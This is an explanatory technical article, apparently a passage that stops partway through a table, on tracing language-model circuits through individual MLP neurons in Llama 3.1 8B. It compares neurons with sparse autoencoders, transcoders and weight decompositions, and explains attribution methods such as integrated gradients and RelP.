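# Circuit tracing with MLP neurons: attributing a language model's predictions to single neurons across a dataset

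## Neurons, logits and circuits in a transformer

Circuit tracing is a technique for explaining a language model's prediction by searching for the few internal components that produce it and the connections between them. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its parts. One motive is oversight, since a traced circuit may reveal reasoning steps that don't appear in the model's output. Researchers have traced circuits through components of different sizes, from whole layers down to single numbers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces them through single neurons, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with about eight billion weights.

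Llama 3.1 8B is a transformer, the design used in most current language models. The prompt "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" is enough to illustrate its parts.

### From the prompt to the logits

The question is one of 50 that Arora and colleagues wrote about state capitals. To answer it, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, although the word "Texas" isn't in the prompt. They gave the question to the chat-tuned version of the model, with the usual markers for user and assistant turns. They started the assistant's turn with "Answer:", so the model should produce the name of the city next.

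A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English text, so the Dallas question is about a dozen tokens, not counting the chat markers. The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector of 4,096 numbers. It then keeps a vector of that length at every token position and repeatedly adds to it. This running sum is called the residual stream.

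The additions come from 32 layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), and each block adds its output to the stream. With $r^{(i)}$ for the residual stream after layer $i$, $a^{(i)}$ for the attention output, $m^{(i)}$ for the MLP output and $e$ for the embeddings,

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}, \qquad r^{(0)} = e.$$

Attention carries information from one position to another. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention heads. At position $q$, each head computes a weighted sum $\sum_k A_{qk} v_k$, where $v_k$ is a vector derived from the stream at position $k$ and the weight $A_{qk}$ sets how much of it position $q$ receives. The sum includes only the current position and earlier ones. Anything the model has computed at "Dallas" can reach the end of the prompt, where the answer has to appear, only through attention. The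 MLP block processes each position separately, using the same weights at every position.

The input to either block first passes through a normalisation step (RMSNorm), which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries to keep its overall size steady. The same step follows the last layer. The model then multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A logit is a raw score and may be negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "Austin" exceeds the logit for "Dallas" by 2, "Austin" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable.

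The final vector at a position is the sum of everything the blocks have written there, so we can ask how much of a logit one component accounts for. The component's own term in the sum may not capture its whole effect, because a component in layer 5 can raise the logit for "Austin" directly, through what it adds to the stream, or indirectly, by changing what later layers compute.

### The gated MLP block and its neurons

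In the original transformer an MLP block had two weight matrices. The first expanded the input vector to a longer one, a function called ReLU set every negative entry to zero, and the second matrix brought the result back to the original length. Llama uses a gated block with three matrices, a design from Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. If $x$ is the normalised residual stream at one position, the block computes

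$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}\,h.$$

The gate projection $W_{\text{gate}}$ and the up projection $W_{\text{up}}$ each map the 4,096 entries of $x$ to 14,336 numbers. SiLU, or Swish, acts on each entry of the gate branch separately, with $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$ and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The down projection $W_{\text{down}}$ maps the 14,336 products back to 4,096 numbers, which the block adds to the stream.

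Shazeer compared such blocks at equal parameter count in a model trained to fill in missing text. The gated version with SiLU reached a held-out log-perplexity of 1.636, compared with 1.677 for ReLU (lower is better). He offered no explanation for the gain.

An MLP neuron is one entry of $h$. Neuron $k$ owns one row of the gate matrix, $g_k$, one row of the up matrix, $u_k$, and one column of the down matrix, $d_k$. Its activation is a single number,

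$$h_k = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_k \cdot x)\,(u_k \cdot x),$$

and the MLP output is the sum of all the neurons' contributions, $m = \sum_k h_k d_k$. So the neuron measures the input along two directions, multiplies the results after passing one of them through SiLU, and adds that multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. The activation changes from token to token, while the three weight vectors stay as training left them.

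With ReLU an activation could be zero or positive. In a gated block it can take either sign, because the up branch has no floor. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out the cases, and a few made-up inputs show how they work:

| Gate input $g_k \cdot x$ | After SiLU | Up input $u_k \cdot x$ | Activation $h_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
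| 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 2 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −2 | 0.54 |
| −8 | −0.003 | 2 | −0.005 |

When the gate input is strongly positive, the neuron can activate strongly, and its activation has the same sign as the up branch. When the gate input is strongly negative, the activation is close to zero. For slightly negative gate inputs, SiLU is negative, with a minimum of about −0.28, so the activation has the opposite sign to the up branch. These activations are weak, but Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which treating SiLU as ReLU would be misleading.

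A neuron therefore changes the stream as much at an activation of −5.72 as at 5.72, but it subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. The sign has no meaning by itself, because reversing both $u_k$ and $d_k$ would flip every activation without changing the model's behaviour. Distinguishing the signs still matters because one neuron can respond to two different kinds of text, one for each sign. Arora and colleagues give the example of a neuron in the upper layers of Llama 3.1 8B whose strongest positive activations are on the English pronoun "it" and whose strongest negative ones are on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Their notation includes the sign, so L23/N8079− means neuron 8,079 of layer 23 where its activation is negative, with both numbers counted from zero.

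The model has 458,752 MLP neurons, 14,336 in each of its 32 layers, and each neuron has an activation at every token position. A 30-token prompt therefore produces nearly 13.8 million activations. The MLP matrices hold about 5.6 billion weights, some 70 per cent of the whole model. A tracing method has to find the few dozen or few hundred activations that matter for predicting "Austin".

### Circuits and ablation

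The model's computation on a prompt forms a graph in which each step takes in the results of earlier steps. Arora and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph $C = (V, E)$ of that graph for a particular behaviour. The nodes $V$ are individual units, here MLP neurons. The edges $E$ are directed, and each has a weight that expresses how strongly one node influences another. Influence runs only from lower layers to higher ones, and from a token position to itself or to later positions. Both the nodes and the edges can differ between inputs, so the circuit for the Dallas question may differ from the one for a question about Oakland.

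The same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes. Its weights are the same at both, but its input, its activation and the parts of the network its output can reach are different. For example, in one of the paper's grammar tasks, the model has to continue prompts like "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". Neuron L19/N12056 appears in the circuit on the subject noun, the preposition after it and the last noun before the verb, with attribution scores of 0.151, 0.037 and 0.091. These scores estimate how much of the preference for the right verb the neuron accounts for at each position. Merging the three nodes into one would hide that most of the neuron's effect starts at "secretaries", several words before the verb.

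Researchers use ablation to check whether a component matters. They replace its activation with a fixed value, run the rest of the computation, and see how the output changes. If ablating a neuron lowers the logit for "Austin", the neuron was contributing to that answer on that prompt. The fixed value can be zero or the neuron's average over a dataset (mean ablation). Zero is simpler, but it may put the network into a state unlike any it reaches on ordinary text, for example if the neuron's activation is normally 2 on every input.

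### From attention heads back to neurons

Circuit tracing grew out of experiments of this kind. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) borrowed a method that statisticians use to test, for instance, whether a drug works directly or through an intermediate variable. The paper treated a model's internal components, including single neurons, as the intermediate variables between a prompt and its continuation, and studied gender bias with prompts such as "The nurse said that".

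The best-known early circuit was made of attention heads, which are larger components than neurons. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". By intervening on the network, they arrived at an explanation with 26 attention heads in seven classes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) summarises that "name-mover" heads produce the right name and "S-inhibition" heads suppress the wrong one. The explanation was detailed, but it covered a narrow task in a small model, and Wang and colleagues noted gaps in it.

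Activation patching replaces one activation with its value on a contrasting prompt ("The managers" for "The manager", say) and records the change in the output. Each component needs a separate run, which is feasible for a few hundred attention heads but not for 13.8 million neuron activations. Attribution patching uses gradients instead of separate runs. As *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes, a fixed number of passes through the network gives an estimate for every component at once. Each estimate is the slope of the output with respect to the activation, multiplied by the change in that activation. It is accurate only to the extent that the slope stays roughly constant between the activation's two values.

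Attribution methods that needed little compute made it practical to trace small units, but by then many researchers had given up on tracing neurons. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers instead trained a second network whose units were meant to be easier to interpret.

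One such network is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It takes an activation vector $x$ from the model, computes a longer vector of features $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)$, and reconstructs $x$ as $\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the features, so that only a few features are active on any input. Marks and colleagues include the reconstruction errors, $x - \hat{x}$, as separate nodes in the circuits they trace.

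Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs its input, a transcoder uses the input of an MLP block to predict the block's output through a set of sparsely active features, so it can replace the block. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended this to the cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained versions with up to 30 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a smaller 18-layer model, replacing the MLP blocks with the largest cross-layer transcoder left the top next token unchanged on only half of a varied set of prompts. Because the replacement can change the model's prediction, they add the missing error back in when they trace a particular prompt.

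Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that training such a substitute takes considerable effort up front, and that most of their procedure would also work on plain MLP neurons. In 2026, Arora and colleagues traced circuits through the neurons of the unmodified model, using a gradient method that needs one backward pass. They reported circuits about as small as those built from SAE features. This claim reopened the dispute over whether neurons are suitable units for tracing. On the Dallas question, they found separate groups of neurons for Texas and for naming a capital, without training a second network.

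## Which unit to trace: neuron activations, layer outputs or learned features

Researchers have to decide what the nodes of a circuit will be before they can trace one. In an MLP block they can use the neuron activations, which are the entries of $h$, or the coordinates of the MLP output $m$, after the down projection. They can train an SAE or a transcoder and use its features. They can also set activations aside and split the weight matrices into simpler pieces, known as subcomponents. For Llama 3.1 8B the options compare as follows:

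| Unit | Number per layer | Where it comes from | Do all the units together reproduce the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP activation | 14,336 | The model | Exactly |
| Coordinate of the MLP output | 4,096 | The model | Exactly |
| SAE feature | 32,768 in the SAEs that Arora and colleagues used | A second network | Approximately |
| Weight subcomponent | The researcher's choice | A trained decomposition of the weights | Approximately |

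Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons with learned features underrated neurons because they treated coordinates of the MLP output as neurons. Only one matrix multiplication separates neuron activations from the MLP output, but it removes the property that makes single activations worth examining.

### Axes that the architecture fixes

A vector's coordinates depend on the axes we use to describe it. A basis is privileged when the architecture encourages features to align with its axes, because the architecture applies an operation that would act differently if the axes were rotated.

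If an MLP block has two neurons and the inputs to its ReLU are (3, −1), the ReLU outputs (3, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives about (2.83, 1.41). Both entries are positive, so the ReLU doesn't change them, and rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). The rotated block computes a different function because ReLU acts on each entry separately, so what it removes depends on the choice of axes.

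In Llama's gated block, SiLU and the entry-by-entry product of the two branches each fix the neuron axes. Even without SiLU, rotating both branches would change the products.

The MLP output, by contrast, has no preferred coordinates. Suppose it is (3, 1), and a neuron in a later layer has weights (1, 2) for it, so the neuron's input is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives about (1.41, 2.83) and (−0.71, 2.12), and the sum of the products is still 5. In a full transformer, one could rotate everything the blocks write to the residual stream, along with every matrix that takes its input from there, without changing the predictions. RMSNorm doesn't prevent this, because it divides by the vector's overall size, which a rotation preserves, and one can multiply its learned scale factors into the next matrix. A concept may happen to lie along one of the 4,096 coordinates,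 but the architecture doesn't make that more likely than any other direction.

The choice of unit then affects how concentrated the attribution scores are. Let $s$ be the slope of the target with respect to the MLP output. If a unit's score is its value times the slope, both choices divide the same total:

$$s \cdot m = \sum_{j=1}^{4096} s_j m_j = \sum_{k=1}^{14336} h_k\,(s \cdot d_k).$$

A neuron's output vector $d_k$ generally has thousands of nonzero entries, so one neuron with a large effect can appear as small scores on thousands of output coordinates, mixed with the effects of other neurons.

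In an appendix, Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients, which averages slopes along a path between two activation values, to score units on four subject-verb agreement tasks. They averaged the scores over 300 pairs of prompts per task, where the prompts in a pair differ in whether the subject is singular or plural ("The parent", "The parents"). Scores for MLP activations had a wider spread than those for MLP outputs, attention outputs or the residual stream, both in the bulk of the distribution and in its tails. Because a circuit includes the highest-scoring units first, heavier tails mean that fewer units are needed to reach a given total score.

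They also counted how many of the top 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units fell in each layer. The top MLP outputs were highly concentrated in the last two layers, and the top residual stream units tended to be in later layers. Attention outputs were erratic, with unusually high scores in a few layers. MLP activations were spread more evenly across the layers. This spread is useful when the model has to carry the subject's number past other words, because a circuit made mostly of late units would show little beyond the final choice of verb. In sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the top neurons at the subject noun were generally in the middle layers, while those at the last noun were in very late layers.

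Circuits of MLP activations are roughly a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, and Arora and colleagues hypothesize that this is because the activations have a privileged basis. The score statistics are consistent with that explanation but don't rule out others. A more direct test would be to randomly rotate the activations before scoring them and see whether the size advantage disappears.

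### The case against neurons

A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will. The argument that they mostly don't starts with superposition. If a model spreads its concepts over many neurons, it will have neurons that respond to unrelated things. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda add in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that the interpretable features found by SAEs are typically combinations of a very large number of neurons. Each of these neurons has its own nonlinearity, so following such a feature through an MLP block could require tracing more neurons than anyone can examine.

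Superposition alone doesn't imply that a circuit of neurons must be large. A model may need combinations of neurons to represent all its concepts and still depend on a few hundred neurons for one prediction. Ablation experiments are needed to test this for each behaviour. For subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough.

A neuron's unrelated responses are also less of a problem when the prompt is known. Neuron L19/N12056, which had a high score at "secretaries", has strong negative activations on plural subjects in English. Its positive activations are less clean, and seem to be on Spanish and Portuguese verbs meaning "to be able to". We can ignore those verbs when the prompt is an English sentence about secretaries. This is harder when researchers combine traces from thousands of prompts, because the same neuron may appear in them for different reasons.

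Arora and colleagues also suggest that newer architectures may favour sparse activations. Gated MLPs may let a model hold more features without losing sparsity, and mixture-of-experts models route each input through only some of their MLP blocks. If so, evidence about neurons in older models may not apply to newer ones.

Dunefsky and colleagues had another reason for moving away from existing methods. They wanted connections that hold for the model in general, and tracing on one prompt can't provide these. In their example, an experiment on one input shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. It leaves open whether English surnames would activate the later feature too, or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to. With transcoders, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to a later feature $i'$ at the same token is

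$$z_i\,(f_{\text{dec},i} \cdot f_{\text{enc},i'}),$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $f_{\text{dec},i}$ is the vector it adds to the stream, and $f_{\text{enc},i'}$ is the direction along which the later feature measures its input. Only $z_i$ changes with the prompt.

They directed this criticism at tracing SAE features through an MLP block, where the slope between two features varies with the input. It applies only partly to neurons. The product $d_k \cdot g_{k'}$ is also fixed, and apart from normalisation it gives the direct effect of neuron $k$ on the gate input of a later neuron $k'$. But a gated neuron multiplies its two branches, so the effect of $k$ on the activation of $k'$ still depends on the rest of the input to $k'$.

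These objections bear on two claims that discussions of neurons often confuse. The first is that a few neurons suffice for a behaviour, which researchers can check by ablating the rest. The second is that people can interpret those neurons, but a small circuit could consist entirely of neurons that nobody understands. On the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues kept 257 neurons but based their account on 23 whose descriptions seemed particularly meaningful, so the evidence that the model uses neurons is broader than the evidence that we can say what each one does.

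Arora and colleagues argue that until researchers know what properties the true features have, it is prudent to study neurons as fully as possible first. They don't claim that neurons are the model's true units, the parts into which its computation really divides. Small, readable circuits wouldn't establish that, since another set of units might give circuits that are just as small and readable.

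### The case against learned features

People can often interpret learned features. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on the same layer of a model with 410 million parameters. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, without knowing which network each feature came from. The main objections to learned features concern what they leave out or distort.

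Learned features don't reproduce the model exactly. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. In their graphs the missing part appears as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there. When they traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Neuron activations add up to the MLP output exactly, so a neuron trace doesn't need error nodes for the MLP blocks. It may still omit neurons that matter, but researchers can examine them later.

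The features may also be too specific. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became less general as the transcoder grew. In feature absorption, a related problem, a specific feature takes over cases from a general one, which can leave, for example, a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. To compensate, Ameisen and colleagues grouped related features by hand. Neuron circuits need grouping too, because a reasonably comprehensive one has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge.

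A learned substitute can also simplify the computation in a misleading way. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path through seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in the first layer. Shorter paths are easier to follow, and Ameisen and colleagues report an average length of 2.3 for cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 for per-layer ones. But the shorter graph left out a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. If the model contains that chain, the simpler graph misrepresents the model.

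Learned features also take compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters would take about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU. For the 9-billion-parameter model, it would take about 3,844 hours, with a larger dictionary and more training text. Researchers who want to follow a circuit through a model's training need still more compute, because the features have to fit the model at each stage.

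### The comparison with thresholded neurons

Ameisen and colleagues compared neurons with the features from two types of transcoder. They set every neuron activation below a threshold to zero and treated the remaining neurons as features. They tried a range of thresholds because they had found that neurons become easier to interpret at higher activations. Across that range, both types of transcoder substantially outperformed the neurons on reconstruction, sparsity and automated measures of interpretability. To compare whole graphs, they chose a threshold at which the neurons were about as interpretable as the features in their smallest dictionaries.

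Arora and colleagues consider this comparison incomplete. They note that Ameisen and colleagues don't report the smallest change, which would have been to keep the gradient-based tracing algorithm and replace the features with neurons.

The difference matters because a neuron with a large activation can have a small effect on the target, and the reverse. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 6 and each unit of activation adds 0.01 to the target, while neuron B has an activation of 0.5 and each unit adds 2. Neuron A contributes 0.06 and neuron B contributes 1. An activation threshold of 1 keeps A and deletes B, whereas ranking by contribution puts B first. In a gated model, the threshold would also delete every negative activation, however strong, unless it used absolute values. Arora and colleagues leave every neuron at its actual activation while they compute the scores, then drop the low-scoring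 neurons.

Transcoders still did clearly better than strongly active neurons in a broader test, in which Ameisen and colleagues used each to stand in for all the MLP blocks on varied text. Arora and colleagues ran their ablations on narrow tasks, for which a small part of the network may be enough. They also measured neurons against SAEs, and compared neurons with cross-layer transcoders only through case studies in a different model. Neither paper makes the direct comparison needed to settle the question.

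### Training sparse models and decomposing weights

Another response is to train a model whose own neurons are easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, this left about one weight in a thousand. Each neuron then has few connections, so the model is less able to spread a concept over many neurons.

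They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, and searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a set accuracy with every node outside it fixed at its mean. Circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges (nonzero weights between the remaining nodes) than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. A dense model has a nonzero weight between almost every pair of nodes that could be connected, so part of the gap may come from the density of its weights rather than the number of neurons it uses.

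The circuits are simple enough to describe in full. One determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, using 12 nodes and 9 edges. The first MLP block produces one signal that detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the position where the string has to close. Another circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over the context. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average, and the complete model did fail on longer lists. A successful prediction like this is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone.

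Weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They are also hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In preliminary experiments, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between the activations of the two. The approach can then be applied to existing models, but it again relies on a learned approximation.

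Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, leave the model as it is and decompose its weights. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, the subcomponents, plus a small remainder:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}.$$

Each subcomponent measures the input along one direction, $V_c$, and adds a multiple of one vector, $U_c$, to the output. The down projection is already a sum of this form over neurons, $W_{\text{down}} = \sum_k d_k e_k^{\top}$, where $e_k$ has a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. The decomposition can use other directions, and more of them than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can accommodate superposition.

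A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is at each token. Training pushes down the number of subcomponents rated necessary and penalises any change in the model's output when the others are partly or wholly removed. The removals include random combinations and combinations that an adversarial search found especially damaging. This test is stricter than ablating everything outside a circuit at once. For example, if one component adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a joint ablation would suggest that neither matters. Removing only one shifts the logit by 3, so both are necessary under the stricter test.

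The rule makes the idea of a true unit somewhat more concrete. Bushnaq and colleagues call components that meet all their criteria strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms, provided one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, they found that an average of 205 of the 38,912 subcomponents were necessary at each token position. When they increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of active transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary size. This is good evidence that the method avoids feature splitting, at least in a small model.

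The reconstruction is weaker. Keeping only the necessary subcomponents raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8 to 12 per cent of its training compute. The output was moderately robust to 20 steps of adversarial search but failed completely by 160. The decomposition had a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders when each method used its standard training objective, but had no clear advantage when the objectives matched. Some subcomponents also seemed to share a problem with gated neurons, having unrelated roles for positive and negative inputs.

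Decomposing weights has an advantage in attention layers, which have no MLP neurons to trace. Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of subcomponents that directs attention to recent tokens in several heads at once, and removing their interaction eliminated that attention. But so far they have applied the method to a model with less than one per cent of the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B.

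## How much a neuron contributes to a prediction

Activation patching, which reruns the model with a neuron's activation taken from a contrasting prompt, is the most direct way to find out how much the neuron contributes. Let $T$ be the target, the number we want to explain, such as the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is". If a neuron's activation is $h$ on "The parents" and $h'$ on "The parent", its effect is

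$$T(h) - T(h'),$$

where $T(h')$ comes from running the model on "The parents" with that one activation changed to $h'$. If the target falls from 3 to 2.4, the effect is 0.6. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, treat such effects as the ground truth for faster methods. They subtract in the opposite order, so in their notation a component that supports the right answer has a negative effect.

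Patching all 13.8 million neuron activations on a 30-token prompt one at a time would take about 38 hours at a hundredth of a second per run, and the results would cover only one prompt and one target. Circuit tracing therefore estimates the contributions of all neurons at once.

### Activation times gradient

Attribution patching gives the simplest estimate. If the slope, or gradient, $\partial T/\partial h$ stays constant between $h$ and $h'$, then

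$$T(h') \approx T(h) + (h' - h)\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial h}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T(h) - T(h') \approx (h - h')\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial h}.$$

With $h' = 0$, the estimate is the activation times the gradient. A backward pass from the target applies the chain rule layer by layer towards the input and gives the gradient for every activation in the model. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass, plus another forward pass if $h'$ comes from a second prompt.

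The formula replaces a curve with its tangent at the actual activation, so it is inaccurate where the curve has flattened out, which is called saturation. Suppose the target depends on a neuron through a sigmoid, $T(h) = 4\sigma(h)$, and the activation is 6. The slope there is about 0.01, so activation times gradient gives a score of 0.06. But setting the neuron to zero would lower the target by 1.99, from 3.99 to 2, which is more than 30 times the estimate. Attention can saturate in a similar way. Once a head gives nearly all its weight to one position, a small change in its inputs barely alters the weights, although a large change would.

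Normalisation causes a different problem. Making a vector 10 per cent longer doesn't change the output of RMSNorm, so the slope in the direction of the vector is zero, and the scores of its entries add up to zero. For the vector (3, 4), RMSNorm divides by 3.54, and the first output is 0.85. Activation times gradient gives the first entry a score of 0.54 and the second a score of −0.54. The second score is negative because a larger second entry increases the divisor and shrinks the first output. But we can't use these scores to divide the output of 0.85 between the two entries. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe the same effect in LayerNorm, a related operation, as "relevance collapse".

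These errors can be severe in a deep network. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.006) between attribution patching and activation patching.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, or IG, averages the slope along a path from the baseline $h'$ to the actual activation $h$. If $h_\alpha = h' + \alpha(h - h')$ is the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along, the score is

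$$\mathrm{IG} = (h - h')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial T}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h_\alpha} d\alpha \;\approx\; (h - h')\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial T}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h_{i/n}}.$$

If only one neuron's activation changes along the path, the integral exactly equals its activation patching effect, because adding up a function's slopes between two points gives the change in the function. In the sigmoid example, the integral with a zero baseline is 1.99. The sum approximates this as 1.69 with ten steps, because the slope changes quickly near zero and the formula samples it only at the upper end of each step.

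Arora and colleagues used ten steps of integrated gradients (IG), so their scores took ten backward passes. Ten passes can cover so many neurons only if many of them change together, and then a neuron's score may differ from the effect of patching it alone. Suppose the target is the product of two activations, both equal to 2. Setting either to zero reduces the target from 4 to 0, so each has a patching effect of 4. If both increase from zero together, exact IG gives each a score of 2. The scores add up to the target of 4, whereas the patching effects add up to 8.

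IG was originally a method for scoring a network's inputs, and researchers have adapted it to hidden neurons in several ways. Marks and colleagues introduced the version above for their sparse feature circuits. It treats the neuron as if it were an input, and Arora and colleagues call it IG-activations. Conductance instead moves the model's inputs from a baseline to their actual values. At each step it multiplies the neuron's gradient by the change in its activation since the previous step, then sums the products. IG-inputs follows the same path but averages the gradients and multiplies that average by the total change in the activation.

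Conductance and IG-inputs can disagree if a neuron activates suddenly. Suppose its activation stays at 0 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 5, and rises to 4 in the second, where the gradient is 1. Conductance gives 5 × 0 + 1 × 4 = 4. IG-inputs multiplies the average gradient, 3, by the total change, 4, and gives 12, because it includes the large gradient from the first step, when the activation didn't change. Arora and colleagues consider conductance arguably the most principled of the adaptations, but note that recent benchmarks don't use it. Their own comparison of neurons with SAE features uses IG-activations.

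### RelP and the replacement model

RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. It comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that sends a model's output backwards through the layers and uses fixed rules to divide it among the inputs at each step. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used these rules to estimate the effects of patching. Arora and colleagues developed the method concurrently and were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons. With a zero baseline, it works as follows:

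1. Run the model on the prompt. Store the activations, the divisor in each RMSNorm, the sigmoid factor $\sigma(g_k \cdot x)$ in each neuron and the attention weights $A_{qk}$.
2. Treat the divisors, sigmoid factors and attention weights as constants. RMSNorm then divides by a fixed number, SiLU multiplies by a fixed number, and each attention head adds up its value vectors with fixed weights.
3. Run a backward pass from the target, halving the gradient wherever it passes through the product of the gate and up branches.
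4. Multiply each neuron's activation by the gradient that reaches it.

The model with these constants is the replacement model. If $T_{\text{rep}}$ is its target, with the halving included in the gradient, the score of neuron $k$ at one token position is

$$\mathrm{RelP}_k = h_k\,\frac{\partial T_{\text{rep}}}{\partial h_k}.$$

The replacement model's gradients differ from the original's, but its outputs on this prompt are the same because the constants are the values that the original computed. Those constants would be wrong on another prompt, so each prompt needs its own replacement model. This doesn't require a separate copy of the weights, since the program excludes the frozen quantities from its gradient calculation. Arora and colleagues then test the resulting circuits by ablation in the original model.

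Freezing the RMSNorm divisor removes the cancellation in the earlier example. With the divisor fixed at 3.54, the first output is 3/3.54, or about 0.85, all of which is attributed to the first entry and none to the second.

For SiLU, the true slope at a gate input of 2 is 1.09, while the frozen sigmoid gives 0.88. The frozen slope equals the average slope of SiLU between 0 and 2, so for this step alone RelP matches exact IG from zero. At a gate input of −2, the true slope is −0.09, because SiLU falls slightly as its input rises from −2 towards −1.28, while the frozen slope is positive, at 0.12. The true slope describes the effect of a small change, but the frozen slope is more useful for finding how much of the output we would lose if the input went to zero.

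These rules depend on the architecture. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list several options even for ordinary linear layers, including one meant to reduce noise and another that emphasises positive contributions. Arora and colleagues leave the gradients of linear layers unchanged. RelP therefore requires more choices than plain gradients, and different rules could produce different scores.

### The half rule and conservation

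With the sigmoid factor fixed at $s$, a gated neuron computes $s\,(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)$. The input still appears in both branches, so doubling it multiplies the activation by four.

Let the input be $x = (2, 1)$, with gate weights $g = (1, 0)$ and up weights $u = (1, 1)$. The gate input is 2 and the up input is 3. The sigmoid of 2 is 0.881, so the activation is 0.881 × 2 × 3 ≈ 5.28. By the product rule, the gradient with respect to input $i$ is

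$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i} = s\,\big[g_i\,(u \cdot x) + u_i\,(g \cdot x)\big].$$

For the two inputs this gives 0.881 × (3 + 2) = 4.40 and 0.881 × (0 + 2) = 1.76:

| Input | Value | Gradient | Score without halving | Score with halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 4.40 | 8.81 | 4.40 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0.88 |
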